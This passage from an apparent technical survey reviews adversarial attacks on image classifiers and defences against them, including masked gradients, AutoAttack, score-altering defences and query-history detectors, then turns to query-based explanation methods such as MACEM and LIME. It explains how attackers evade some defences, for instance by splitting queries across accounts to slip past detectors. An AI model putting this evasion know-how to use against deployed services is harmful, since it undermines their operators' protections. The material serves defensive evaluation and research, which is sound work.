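Uesato and colleagues tested five defences. At each step of their query attack, they averaged many gradient estimates from SPSA, Spall's simultaneous perturbation method. They also ran gradient attacks where practical.

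| Defence | Data and L∞ limit | Initial test | Accuracy | Further test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | Transferred examples | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Transferred examples | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | Transferred examples | 75% | Gradient attack on the whole system | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | Examples transferred from an ensemble | 36% | Gradient attack averaged over the random choices | 1% |
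| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Gradient attack | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

Only some of these results required the query attack. JPEG compression rounds values, so it has no useful gradient. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards more typical ones before classifying it. This takes many steps, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing as it is propagated back through them. SPSA avoided both problems by querying the complete system.

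The denoiser, in contrast, was an ordinary neural network with usable gradients. It had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know which defence they faced. The 75% was measured on adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier, and it collapsed when Uesato and colleagues attacked the denoiser and classifier together.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, was the only defence to hold up. Only 0.2% of images withstood the gradient attack but not SPSA. Uesato and colleagues considered this far from conclusive, but it is consistent with the network having sound gradients. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar check on a later network, which had 61.1% accuracy under a gradient attack and 64.9% under SPSA. SPSA used 40 steps with a batch of 8,192.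 If each member of the batch was a direction requiring two queries, that is about 655,000 queries per image, so a small query budget does not explain why SPSA did worse than the gradient attack.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, whose designers claimed robustness to white-box attacks without proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially, within the limits the original papers set.

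These were white-box attacks. When a defence transformed the image using an operation with no useful gradient, Athalye and colleagues ran the transformation normally but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the transformation barely changes the image, the approximation can simply return the image unchanged. This reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, close to the 10% that Uesato and colleagues reached with queries. When a defence was random, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws.

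One of the defeated defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack. Their own tests also showed only 67% accuracy on examples transferred from another model, which should have been a warning. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30%. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the network easier to attack, probably because the encoded network was trained against a weak attack.

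### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many of these errors arose because designers chose and tuned the attacks used to test their own defences. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Three use gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that needs only the model's output scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

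AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein found that some attacks failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well. Attacks with similar success rates often succeeded on different images. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, so a designer cannot make a defence look better by tuning the attacks poorly.

AutoAttack is the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, cites a large study in which AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures that designers had published. The organisers also invite attacks tailored to particular models, in case designers learn to defeat AutoAttack without removing adversarial examples. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes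 that the leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its best known accuracy, which can come from another attack.

RobustBench includes an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy drops from 94.78% to 0% under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models on unaltered images with that of ordinary models.

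| Data and limit | Models | Mean accuracy, no attack | Mean accuracy, AutoAttack | Mean loss against an ordinary model of similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

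The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the L∞ limit keeps 75.28% accuracy, compared with 59.53% for a 2019 model in RobustBench's documentation. AutoAttack still makes the best model misclassify about a fifth of the images it otherwise classifies correctly. Both accuracies are upper bounds on the models' true robustness, since a stronger attack could lower them.

The last column shows how much less accurate the adversarially trained models are on unaltered images, which means more wrong answers for ordinary users. The figures are approximate because Bunzel had no published accuracy for about half of the architectures and used that of a related architecture instead. With exact matches only, the losses are 7.9, 4.0, 14.0 and 8.5 points. The comparison also does not control for differences in training data or method, so adversarial training may not account for the whole loss.

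### Lower bounds from certificates

Attacks can only lower the estimate of robust accuracy, so showing that a model is robust requires a proof. Chen and Liu distinguish empirical robustness, which is performance against known attacks, from certified robustness, which holds against every attack within a stated limit.

A simple certificate uses a bound on how fast the margin can change. If an image has a margin of 2, and the margin can change by at most 4 per unit of L2 distance, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the label. It is hard to find a valid bound that is tight enough to certify much. Some methods replace the search for the worst input with an easier problem that covers every permitted input and some impossible ones. If the easier problem contains no error, no permitted change to the image can alter its label.

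Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy. If attacks leave 600 of 1,000 images unbroken and a certificate covers 400 of them, robust accuracy lies between 40% and 60%. The 200 images that are neither broken nor certified are undecided, because the attack may have been too weak or the proof too loose.

Queries alone can certify a system that uses randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. They cannot certify an arbitrary network, because its output could change between the queried points. With smoothing, a small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25 per value, a label that wins at least 99% of the votes is safe against any change with an L2 size below about 0.58. The tester estimates the 99%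 from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Each answer also requires running the model many times.

### Adding noise to the answers

Some defences are designed to disrupt the attacker's search without changing the model. The simplest add random noise to each input before classification or to the scores afterwards. Random search and gradient estimation both depend on comparing the model's outputs, and noise makes small differences hard to detect.

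Suppose a service adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every logit. The margin is the difference between two logits, so the difference between two images' margins involves four noisy logits and has a standard deviation of 2. If one image's true margin is lower by 0.1, a single comparison is little better than a guess. An attacker can reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 by submitting each image 400 times and averaging the answers, but one comparison then takes 800 queries.

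Averaging is unnecessary when a change to the image moves the margin by more than the noise does. This may be why Square Attack, which begins with large patches, copes better with noise than attacks that estimate gradients. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) added noise of this size to a CIFAR-10 network's logits and gave each attack 1,000 queries per image. Under an L∞ limit, the success rate of Bandits fell from 98.0% to 47.7%, while Square Attack's fell from 99.4% to 64.1%.

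Noise also gives ordinary users wrong answers. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, added noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. The network then misclassified 26 of them at a noise level of 0.01 and 42 at 0.02. Javeri and colleagues report an accuracy loss of only 0.2% on ImageNet at a level of 0.01, but they sampled photographs at random, so the noise could also have corrected some of the network's existing errors. In either case, some users get different labels when they submit the same photograph twice.

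Random logit scaling avoids this problem by multiplying all the logits by the same random positive number. The order of the classes stays the same, so the label never changes, but the confidence becomes unreliable.

### Altering the scores

A service can also change its scores according to a fixed rule that misleads the attacker. A 2022 defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) divides the margins into intervals and reverses the slope within each. In its linear version, with intervals of length 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker who has improved the image therefore sees a worse result and discards the change.

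An attacker can counter AAA by preferring changes that appear to give worse results. Fu and colleagues modified Square Attack to switch between lowering and raising the reported margin whenever it stops making progress. They also overcame much of the protection of AAA's sine version, which mixes rising and falling slopes to resist attackers who simply reverse direction.

Their own method, Dashed Line Defense, cuts each interval into thin slices and alternates between two rules. Let m be the true margin, τ the length of an interval, b the lower end of the interval that contains m, and h a number between 0 and 1. The reported margin is

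> b + hτ + (1 − h)(m − b) in half of the slices, and b + hτ − h(m − b) in the others

With the published settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a true margin of 4.4 appears as 4.88. If the attacker then finds an image with a true margin of 4.0, it appears as 0.6, so the attack accepts it. A further improvement to 2.0 appears as 3.2, so the attack rejects it. Every true margin between 0 and 4 appears larger than 0.6, so the search is stuck unless a single change takes the true margin below zero.

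Fu and colleagues prove that a randomised version of the defence stops ordinary random search with high probability, even with unlimited queries. If each step can change the model's true scores only slightly, the attack's chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps needed to cross an interval. The proof does not cover attackers who sometimes accept worse results or steps large enough to jump across an interval.

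The experiments therefore included two variants of Square Attack that accept some worse results. One accepts them with a fixed probability, and the other uses simulated annealing, in which the probability falls over time. The table gives the accuracy of WideResNet-50, a convolutional network, on images it classified correctly before the attack. The L∞ limit was 0.05 and the budget was 2,500 queries.

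| Attack | No defence | Input noise, 0.02 | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Standard Square Attack | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverses when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Fixed chance of accepting worse | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

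Under the strongest attack on each defence, Dashed Line Defense kept the highest accuracy, at 60.9%, followed by input noise at 53.1%. It also ranked first on two other networks, with 66.3% on RegNet-Y and 81.4% on MaxViT-T.

But the 60.9% figure is a poor measure of how well the defence works, because the attack that produced it is weak. Simulated annealing left 58.1% accuracy even on the undefended network, which standard Square Attack reduced to 1.6%. Fu and colleagues describe the result as an equilibrium in which attacker and defender both play optimally, but this applies only to the few tactics they tried. They did not test an attacker who knows the formula for the reported margin and tries to work out which true margins are consistent with each answer.

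Users still get the correct label but lose an accurate confidence score. With two classes, a logit margin of 4 means about 98% confidence, while a reported margin of 0.6 means about 65%. Someone who sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer would therefore send many that the model had classified with high confidence.

### Gradient confusion

Javeri and colleagues designed a defence that uses the model's own gradients to choose misleading scores. For each query, it computes how the logits respond to changes in the input. It then searches for scores that are close to the true ones but have an apparent gradient pointing as far as possible from the one that would help an attacker. It preserves the top class and always returns the same scores for the same input, so averaging repeated queries does not help the attacker.

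The table shows attack success rates on a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per image. SignHunter estimates the signs of the gradient, and BruSLeAttack changes only a few pixels.

| Attack | No defence | Input noise | Logit noise | Random scaling | AAA, sine | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits, L2 | 82.7% | 11.6% | 12.5% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Bandits, L∞ | 98.0% | 41.5% | 47.7% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
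| Square Attack, L2 | 87.8% | 24.9% | 21.0% | 12.8% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Square Attack, L∞ | 99.4% | 80.5% | 64.1% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter, L∞ | 99.0% | 66.5% | 38.8% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| BruSLeAttack, L0 | 79.8% | 82.9% | 68.6% | 51.8% | 66.8% | 38.6% |

Gradient confusion was the best defence against five of the six attacks. It was less effective on the transformer ViT-B/16, where Square Attack under the L∞ limit succeeded on 33.8% of images, compared with 26.7% with AAA as the defence.

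Misleading gradients may not explain these results. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the apparent and true gradients differed by about 25 to 28 degrees on average. If the loss is roughly linear, a step against a gradient that is 28 degrees off still makes 88% of the progress of a step against the true gradient. In a random search with small steps, the same error would reverse only about one in six decisions to keep or reject a change.

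The query counts suggest another explanation. Successful runs of Square Attack under the L∞ limit took 11 queries on average with the defence and 112 without it, so the attack seems to break some defended images almost immediately and get stuck on the rest. This may be because an early perturbed image has a misleadingly low reported margin. If so, the attack would gain very little from a larger query budget but might improve a lot with a different rule for accepting changes.

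Javeri and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16. One averages ten answers to cancel random noise, which is pointless against a defence that always gives the same answer, and it succeeded on 24.0% of images. The other, Pendulum, reverses direction when progress stalls, and it succeeded on 30.1%. Standard Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% on the same network under the L∞ limit. If the adaptive attacks used that limit too, they were weaker than the attack they were meant to improve on, so their results are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

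The defence adds about 15% to the time for each answer. It also distorts the scores more than the alternatives. On ImageNet, the mean L1 distance between the true and returned scores was 0.58, compared with 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for input noise. A distance of 0.58 is equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of confidence between classes, for example by reporting a class at 66% instead of 95%. The mean is higher than the method's limit of 0.5, perhaps because the method rescales the scores after solving its optimisation problem.

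### Why the adversarial examples remain

AAA, random logit scaling, Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion never change the model's predicted label. Whether an image is an adversarial example depends only on that label, so the defended model has exactly the same adversarial examples as the original. Square Attack reduced the undefended WideResNet-50 to 1.6% accuracy, and every adversarial image it found would also fool the same network with Dashed Line Defense. By the upper-bound argument, the defended network's robust accuracy is at most 1.6%, even though its measured accuracy under attack was at least 60.9%.

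An attacker could also find these images by attacking a copy of the network, if its weights are public, and submitting only the finished image. Alternatively, the attacker could ignore the scores and use a label-only attack. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence does not affect such attacks. Altering the scores can therefore protect a model no better than withholding the scores would, because an attacker can always ignore them.

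Label-only attacks can need few enough queries to be relevant here. At the same L∞ limit of 0.05, RayS fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 99.8% of images with a median of 296 queries. If WideResNet-50 is similarly vulnerable, RayS would fool it on about half the images with an eighth of the 2,500 queries that Fu and colleagues allowed. Their strongest attack on Dashed Line Defense succeeded on only 39% of images. RayS would have been a better test of the defence than simulated annealing.

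Noise is a slightly different case because it can change labels, so a noisy model might have fewer inputs that fool it reliably. But Athalye and colleagues defeated random resizing and padding even when they required the model to misclassify an image ten times out of ten, so randomness alone is not evidence that a defence has removed adversarial examples.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that these defences make adversarial examples harder to find with particular score-based attacks. Whether that counts as protection depends on the attacker's time, money and query limits. Athalye and colleagues argue that if an attack takes ten seconds on one model and one second on another, the slower model is no more robust. They also object to tests that limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps. Their argument is persuasive when the attacker runs the model locally. When a service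 charges for queries or limits their number, needing more queries does hinder the attacker, but designers should then report how many more the best available attack needs, considering attacks that use only labels as well.

### Comparing successive queries

A service can also look for signs of an attack in the queries it receives. Gradient estimation and random search submit many nearly identical images, which most customers do not. A query-history detector stores a compact fingerprint of each input, compares every new query with the user's earlier ones, and raises an alarm after too many close matches. The service can then block the account or refuse to answer.

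This mechanism does not depend on scores, so it can also catch label-only attacks, which query many points close to the decision boundary. It leaves the model's answers accurate for users it does not flag. However, the service has to store information about customers' inputs and search it for every query. The mechanism can also flag innocent users who submit similar images, such as successive video frames or several photographs of the same document.

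Adaptive attackers have evaded detectors of similar queries by making their queries look less alike. They could also use several accounts. If a detector raises an alarm after 50 similar queries, an attacker who needs 300 could split them among six or seven accounts, unless the service compares queries across users. Like defences that alter scores, a detector does not remove the model's adversarial examples, and it has nothing to compare a single finished example with. It can still make an attack harder, and Fu and colleagues note that it forces attackers to prioritise saving queries over saving computing time.

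### Training a defence by query

Zeroth-order optimisation can also help build a defence. In *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider someone who wants to protect a model but can only query it, for example because another company owns the weights. They train a denoiser, a network that cleans each image before passing it to the model.

Training the denoiser normally requires the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights. By the chain rule, this gradient has two parts. The first describes how the denoiser's weights affect the cleaned image, and the designer can compute it exactly by backpropagation because the denoiser is theirs. The second describes how the cleaned image affects the model's loss, and the designer estimates it from queries. The number of queries therefore depends on the size of the cleaned image, not on the number of denoiser weights,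 which could be in the millions.

Even so, the estimates are rough. With 20 random directions on a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 values, the expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.0065. Zhang and colleagues use an autoencoder to estimate the gradient in a compressed form of the image. If that form had 200 numbers, 20 directions would give an expected squared cosine of 0.1 for the gradient in the compressed space. But the model then receives a reconstructed image, which may have lost details the model needs.

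Training also takes many queries. With one query for each of 20 directions and one at the starting point, a single pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images needs about 1.05 million queries. The model's owner may charge for these or mistake them for an attack, since many of the images are similar.

The denoiser can change the labels that the system returns, so it can remove adversarial examples, which altering the scores cannot do. It can also support a robustness certificate when combined with randomised smoothing, because a denoiser that handles noisy images well leads more of the noisy copies to receive the same label. Without a certificate, a tester would have to attack the denoiser and the model together. With the high-level guided denoiser, accuracy was 75% under attacks that ignored the denoiser but fell to zero under attacks that took it into account.

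## Experiments that turn queries into explanations

Researchers also use estimated gradients to explain decisions to the people they affect. They began with a method that needed exact gradients, then used queries to estimate the gradients instead.

### Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) for neural networks. Its two parts, pertinent positives and pertinent negatives, come from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but flu is more likely if there are no chills or sputum. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives, whose presence supports the diagnosis, while chills and sputum are pertinent negatives, whose absence supports it.

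A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough for a classifier to keep its decision, and a pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change that decision. For a handwritten 3 from MNIST, the pertinent positive is a set of bright pixels that the network still classifies as a 3 when all the others are black. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the 3 into a 5. In another example, an added line turns a 4 into a 9.

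CEM searches for each part separately. The search for a pertinent positive can only remove bright pixels, and the search for a pertinent negative can only add them. Both can include a penalty for images that an autoencoder reconstructs badly, which keeps the results close to realistic digits. For a handwritten 2, the pertinent positive found without this penalty was only a small piece of the tail. With the penalty, it included a thicker tail and much of the curve, which is easier to recognise but no longer the smallest sufficient part.

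Dhurandhar and colleagues also trained a network to sort a company's invoices by risk and asked experts to judge the explanations for 45 of them. The experts accepted 90.3% of CEM's pertinent positives and 94.7% of its pertinent negatives. They accepted 86.6% of the features LIME offered as pertinent positives and 88.2% of those offered by layer-wise relevance propagation. In a sample of 45, CEM's lead over either method amounts to fewer than two invoices.

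A third test used a network that classified brain scans as autistic or typical. The explanations of its classifications for ten people agreed with earlier findings about brain connectivity, and Dhurandhar and colleagues suggested that such explanations could help reduce diagnostic errors. But the network was right only 61% of the time on two groups of almost equal size, so the explanations are weak evidence about autism.

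### MACEM's two objectives

The 2019 successor, the Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations Method (MACEM), needs only the model's class scores. CEM assumes that zero means a feature is absent, which suits black pixels but not a credit score. MACEM instead gives each feature a base value that represents its being absent or uninformative. Dhurandhar and colleagues prefer users to choose these values, but otherwise use the median for numerical features and the most common value for categorical ones.

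Let x be the altered input, x₀ the original, δ the difference between them and b the list of base values. Let m(x) be the margin, the original class's lead over the best other class. For a pertinent positive, MACEM minimises

> c · max(−m(x), −κ) + β‖x − b‖₁ + ‖x − b‖₂² − γp(x)

where no feature may be farther from its base value than it was in x₀. For a pertinent negative, it minimises

> c · max(m(x), −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² − γp(x)

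where every feature must be at least as far from its base value as it was in x₀.

The first term is a margin loss, as in ZOO, with a floor set by κ. For a pertinent positive, the next two terms measure its distance from the base values, so the search removes as much of the input as it can. For a pertinent negative, they measure its distance from the original input. The last term rewards inputs that are common in the data, if the tester has an estimate p(x) of how common they are.

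### The search loop

Ordinary gradient descent handles the L1 term badly because its slope jumps at zero. MACEM uses FISTA, an algorithm designed for this case, which deals with the L1 term separately. For a pertinent negative, each step works as follows:

1. Estimate the gradient of all the other terms from queries at the current point and at random points nearby.
2. Move δ a short way against the estimate.
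3. Shrink every entry of δ towards zero by β, and set entries smaller than β to exactly zero.
4. Move δ to the nearest permitted value.
5. Continue a little further in the direction of the last change, to build up momentum.

With β = 0.1, the third part turns (0.35, −0.04, 0.12) into (0.25, 0, 0.02). The second feature drops out of the explanation unless a later step brings it back. Of the steps that reach the required lead, MACEM returns the one with the smallest change.

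Shrinking by β, rather than by β times the step size as in textbook FISTA, penalises L1 size more heavily than the objective does whenever the step size is below 1. The printed formula for the gradient estimate divides by μ twice, which is probably a misprint. Using it as written would make the estimate too large by a factor of 1/μ.

Dhurandhar and colleagues used 50 random samples per step and 100 steps. With one more query per step at the current point, a search takes 5,100 queries, and finding both parts of an explanation takes 10,200. This is inefficient for some of their data. For a loan application with 20 features, estimating the gradient one coordinate at a time takes only 21 queries per step, and the estimate is nearly exact if the model is smooth. For their largest inputs, with 4,869 features, 50 random directions capture only about 1% of the gradient's squared length.

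However, their models were trees and forests, whose scores change only in jumps. The smoothing radius has to be large enough to cross these jumps, and the estimated slope depends on the radius.

### Categories without an order

A loan's purpose might be "car", "furniture" or "education", and no gradient points from one to another. MACEM's default solution puts the values in order of frequency. If the most common value occurs c_max times in the data, a value that occurs c times is placed at

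> (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

MACEM places three values with counts of 11, 6 and 1 on a line at 0, 0.5 and 1. It searches along this line and rounds to the nearest value before each query.

This needs no extra queries, but the order has little to do with meaning. Two unrelated purposes with the same count share a position, so a rounded value could stand for either. A pertinent negative can also move only away from the base value, so it can only replace a purpose with a rarer one. If an applicant's purpose is the rarest, MACEM cannot report that a common purpose would have led to approval.

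An alternative is to represent the feature as a set of probabilities, such as 70% car, 20% furniture and 10% education. For each evaluation of the loss, the search draws several purposes at random with these probabilities, queries the model with each and averages the answers. This imposes no order on the categories, but ten draws per evaluation would increase the number of queries in a search from 5,100 to 51,000. Dhurandhar and colleagues used the frequency order in all their experiments.

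### What counts as the smallest change for Alice

In the loan example of Liu and colleagues, Alice needed a risk score of 72 instead of 65, accounts 16 months older on average, and one more month since her last credit inquiry. In raw units, the L1 size of these changes is 24 and their squared L2 size is 49 + 256 + 1 = 306. Account age contributes 256 of the 306, mostly because it is measured in months; in years, it would contribute less than 2.

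Most implementations therefore rescale the features. Suppose risk scores span 100 points, account ages 400 months and times since the last inquiry 24 months. Dividing each change by its feature's span gives 0.07, 0.04 and 0.042. The risk score now contributes about 60% of the squared size and account age about 19%.

Scaling can also change which explanation the search returns. Suppose the network would approve Alice if her risk score alone rose by 12 points, or if her account age alone rose by 20 months. In raw units, the search would return the change in risk score because its squared size is smaller (144 against 400). After rescaling, it would return the change in account age (0.0025 against 0.0144).

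The constraint on base values has an equally large effect. A tutorial for AI Explainability 360, IBM's explanation toolkit, uses the same credit data, and the median risk score in its training data is 72. With that median as the base value, Alice's score of 65 is 7 points away, so a pertinent negative must keep it at 65, lower it, or raise it to at least 79. MACEM's default settings would therefore forbid the change to 72 in her published explanation. The gap between 65 and 79 also makes the search harder, because FISTA's usual convergence guarantees require a permitted set without gaps.

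The tutorial runs the original CEM, with exact gradients, on an applicant who has the same three starting values as Alice and may be the same person. The resulting recommendation is a risk score of 81, an average account age of 66 months and about 21 satisfactory credit accounts instead of 17, and it does not include the time since the last inquiry. The network may not be the one that Liu and colleagues used, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the search method.

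The tutorial's result also changes the profile more than necessary. The search required "good" to lead "bad" by at least 0.2, but in the returned profile it leads by 0.41. If the network is roughly linear between the original and returned profiles, about two thirds of each change would have reversed the decision, and a risk score of 75 or 76 would have been enough.

In this tutorial, CEM is only allowed to raise values, so its explanations can never include paying down credit card debt. This applicant was using 57% of the available credit on cards and similar accounts, and the model associates higher usage with higher risk, so paying down debt could be the most practical advice.

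The tutorial also includes models that a loan officer can read directly, as an alternative to explaining the network. One, made of simple rules and weights, is right on 72.6% of test applicants, compared with 72.2% for the network. An even simpler model is right on 69.7%. It requires a risk score above 75, or above 72 for people with more than 17 satisfactory accounts. The applicant has exactly 17, so the rule shows, without any search, that one more satisfactory account and a score of 73 would be enough.

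### MACEM against LIME on five datasets

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested MACEM on decision trees with at most five levels and on random forests of 100 trees. They compared it with LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME creates many randomly altered versions of an input, queries the model with each, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The coefficients show which features push towards the predicted class.

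LIME does not produce pertinent positives or negatives, so Dhurandhar and colleagues built substitutes. For a pertinent positive, they kept the features with positive coefficients and set those with negative coefficients to their base values. For a pertinent negative, they did the reverse. MACEM's pertinent positives always kept the predicted class and its pertinent negatives always changed it. The table shows how often the LIME substitutes met these conditions for random forests.

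| Data | Records | Features | Pertinent positives that kept the class | Pertinent negatives that changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | 89.6% | 9.0% |
| FICO credit lines | 10,459 | 24 | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Sky survey | 10,000 | 17 | 47.3% | 39.8% |
| Vertebral column | 310 | 6 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Smell of molecules | 476 | 4,869 | 74.2% | 19.2% |

MACEM's perfect score means that its search always found something valid. We can infer little about LIME from this score, because LIME was not designed to find inputs that change a class.

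A second measure was the correlation between the features' importance ranking and the effect of resetting them in the model. For pertinent negatives on random forests, MACEM's correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.82 and LIME's from 0.23 to 0.65. On German Credit the two were almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.46.

The third measure was the number of top features that matched those of an ideal explanation. Dhurandhar and colleagues did not know the ideal, so they used a suitable training example close to the base values. If MACEM's explanation was closer, they used that as the ideal instead. In those cases MACEM matches perfectly by construction, so the measure favours it.

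A better standard was available for the decision trees. A tree with five levels has at most 32 leaves, each covering a box of feature values, so someone who can see the tree's structure can compute the smallest change that reaches each box and take the smallest of these. Comparing MACEM's output with this exact answer would show how much larger than necessary its explanations are.

IBM also had a commercial interest in the method. It applied for a patent in December 2018, naming Dhurandhar and colleagues as inventors, and a patent with the same title followed in November 2022. An independent comparison would be stronger evidence, though IBM's interest is no reason to reject the results.

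### What the experts judged

One finance expert and one neuroscientist who studies smell each judged 50 randomly chosen explanations as reasonable or not, without knowing which method had produced them. For the decision trees, the finance expert accepted 41 of MACEM's pertinent positives and 34 of LIME's. The neuroscientist accepted 43 of MACEM's and 34 of LIME's. The gap was much wider for pertinent negatives.

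| Model and data | LIME: changed the class | LIME: expert accepted | MACEM: changed the class | MACEM: expert accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, German Credit | 10.2% | 30% | 100% | 78% |
| Forest, German Credit | 9.0% | 38% | 100% | 76% |
| Tree, smell | 13.2% | 36% | 100% | 80% |
| Forest, smell | 19.2% | 40% | 100% | 78% |

Dhurandhar and colleagues present these judgements as support for MACEM, and the experts did prefer it. But the experts also accepted two to four times as many of LIME's pertinent negatives as changed the model's decision, and they rejected about a fifth of MACEM's, all of which did change it. They were judging whether an explanation fitted their knowledge of the field, not whether it described the model, and an accurate explanation of a badly trained model should look unreasonable to them.

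### Other explanations from queries

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides a model's score among the features using Shapley values from game theory. Suppose a loan model's score is 0.2 with neither income nor savings, 0.5 with income alone, 0.3 with savings alone and 0.9 with both. Income adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.45. Savings adds 0.1 or 0.4, so its share is 0.25. The shares add up to the total rise of 0.7.

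With 20 features there are over a million combinations, so the query-only version, Kernel SHAP, samples them. Its standard software tries about 2,090 of them and fills in the missing features in each from a set of background records. With 100 such records, one explanation takes about 209,000 model evaluations, while LIME's software uses 5,000 by default. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) uses SHAP's output to build contrastive and then counterfactual explanations, with tests on three small datasets.

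RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) explains an image classifier's predictions by hiding random parts of a photograph, querying the model, and scoring each pixel by the model's average confidence when that pixel is visible. The original experiments used up to 8,000 random masks per image. RISE adds up the masks, weighting each by the model's score. This closely resembles the one-point gradient estimate, which also multiplies each output by a random pattern, and the similarity helps explain why RISE needs so many queries.

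DiCE, from Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), returns several different counterfactual explanations. The original version used gradients, but the DiCE software also includes query-only searches. The simplest search changes features at random until the decision flips, and another uses a genetic algorithm. Alice could choose between a higher risk score and older accounts, which partly avoids the problem of deciding which change is smallest. However, every option may still be infeasible.

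Text is harder because a small numerical change to a word rarely produces another word. Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2022) generate contrastive explanations by making a few edits to a text. A language model keeps the result fluent, and separate classifiers track its attributes. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) extends contrastive explanation to language models' replies by searching for a slightly different prompt that would have produced a contradictory or less preferable reply. The method needs only queries and a way to score how much two replies differ.

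The number of queries grows quickly with the length of the prompt. Trying one replacement for every word of a 200-word prompt takes 200 queries, and each query generates a whole reply. A search that keeps the best replacement from each round takes 1,000 queries over five rounds. Luss and colleagues therefore proposed a second algorithm that works within a fixed query budget.

### How LIME relates to gradient estimation

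Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2021 that a version of LIME for continuous features gives the same explanation, on average, as SmoothGrad, a white-box method that averages the model's gradient over noisy copies of the input. Their version draws altered inputs from a Gaussian distribution centred on the original and fits an unweighted linear model.

If LIME's altered inputs are x + μu, where u has independent standard normal entries, then with unlimited samples the best-fitting slopes are the average of f(x + μu)u/μ. This average is the mean of the one-point gradient estimate, which equals the gradient of the smoothed function f_μ. SmoothGrad averages ∇f(x + μu), which has the same mean. This version of LIME is therefore a gradient estimate from queries, and the theory of such estimates applies to it. Ordinary LIME weights its samples and often converts features into categories, so this result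 does not apply to it exactly.

The result also shows how much the explanation depends on μ. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a rescaled income above 0 and rejects everyone else, and an applicant's income is −0.5. The true slope at that point is zero. With μ = 0.1, almost no samples cross the threshold, so the fitted slope is about 0.00001 and income appears irrelevant. With μ = 1, the slope is about 0.35 and income appears important. The first slope describes the model's behaviour very close to the applicant and the second describes it over a wider range, so neither is wrong, but someone who receives only the explanation cannot tell which range it covers.

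### Repeated runs and base values

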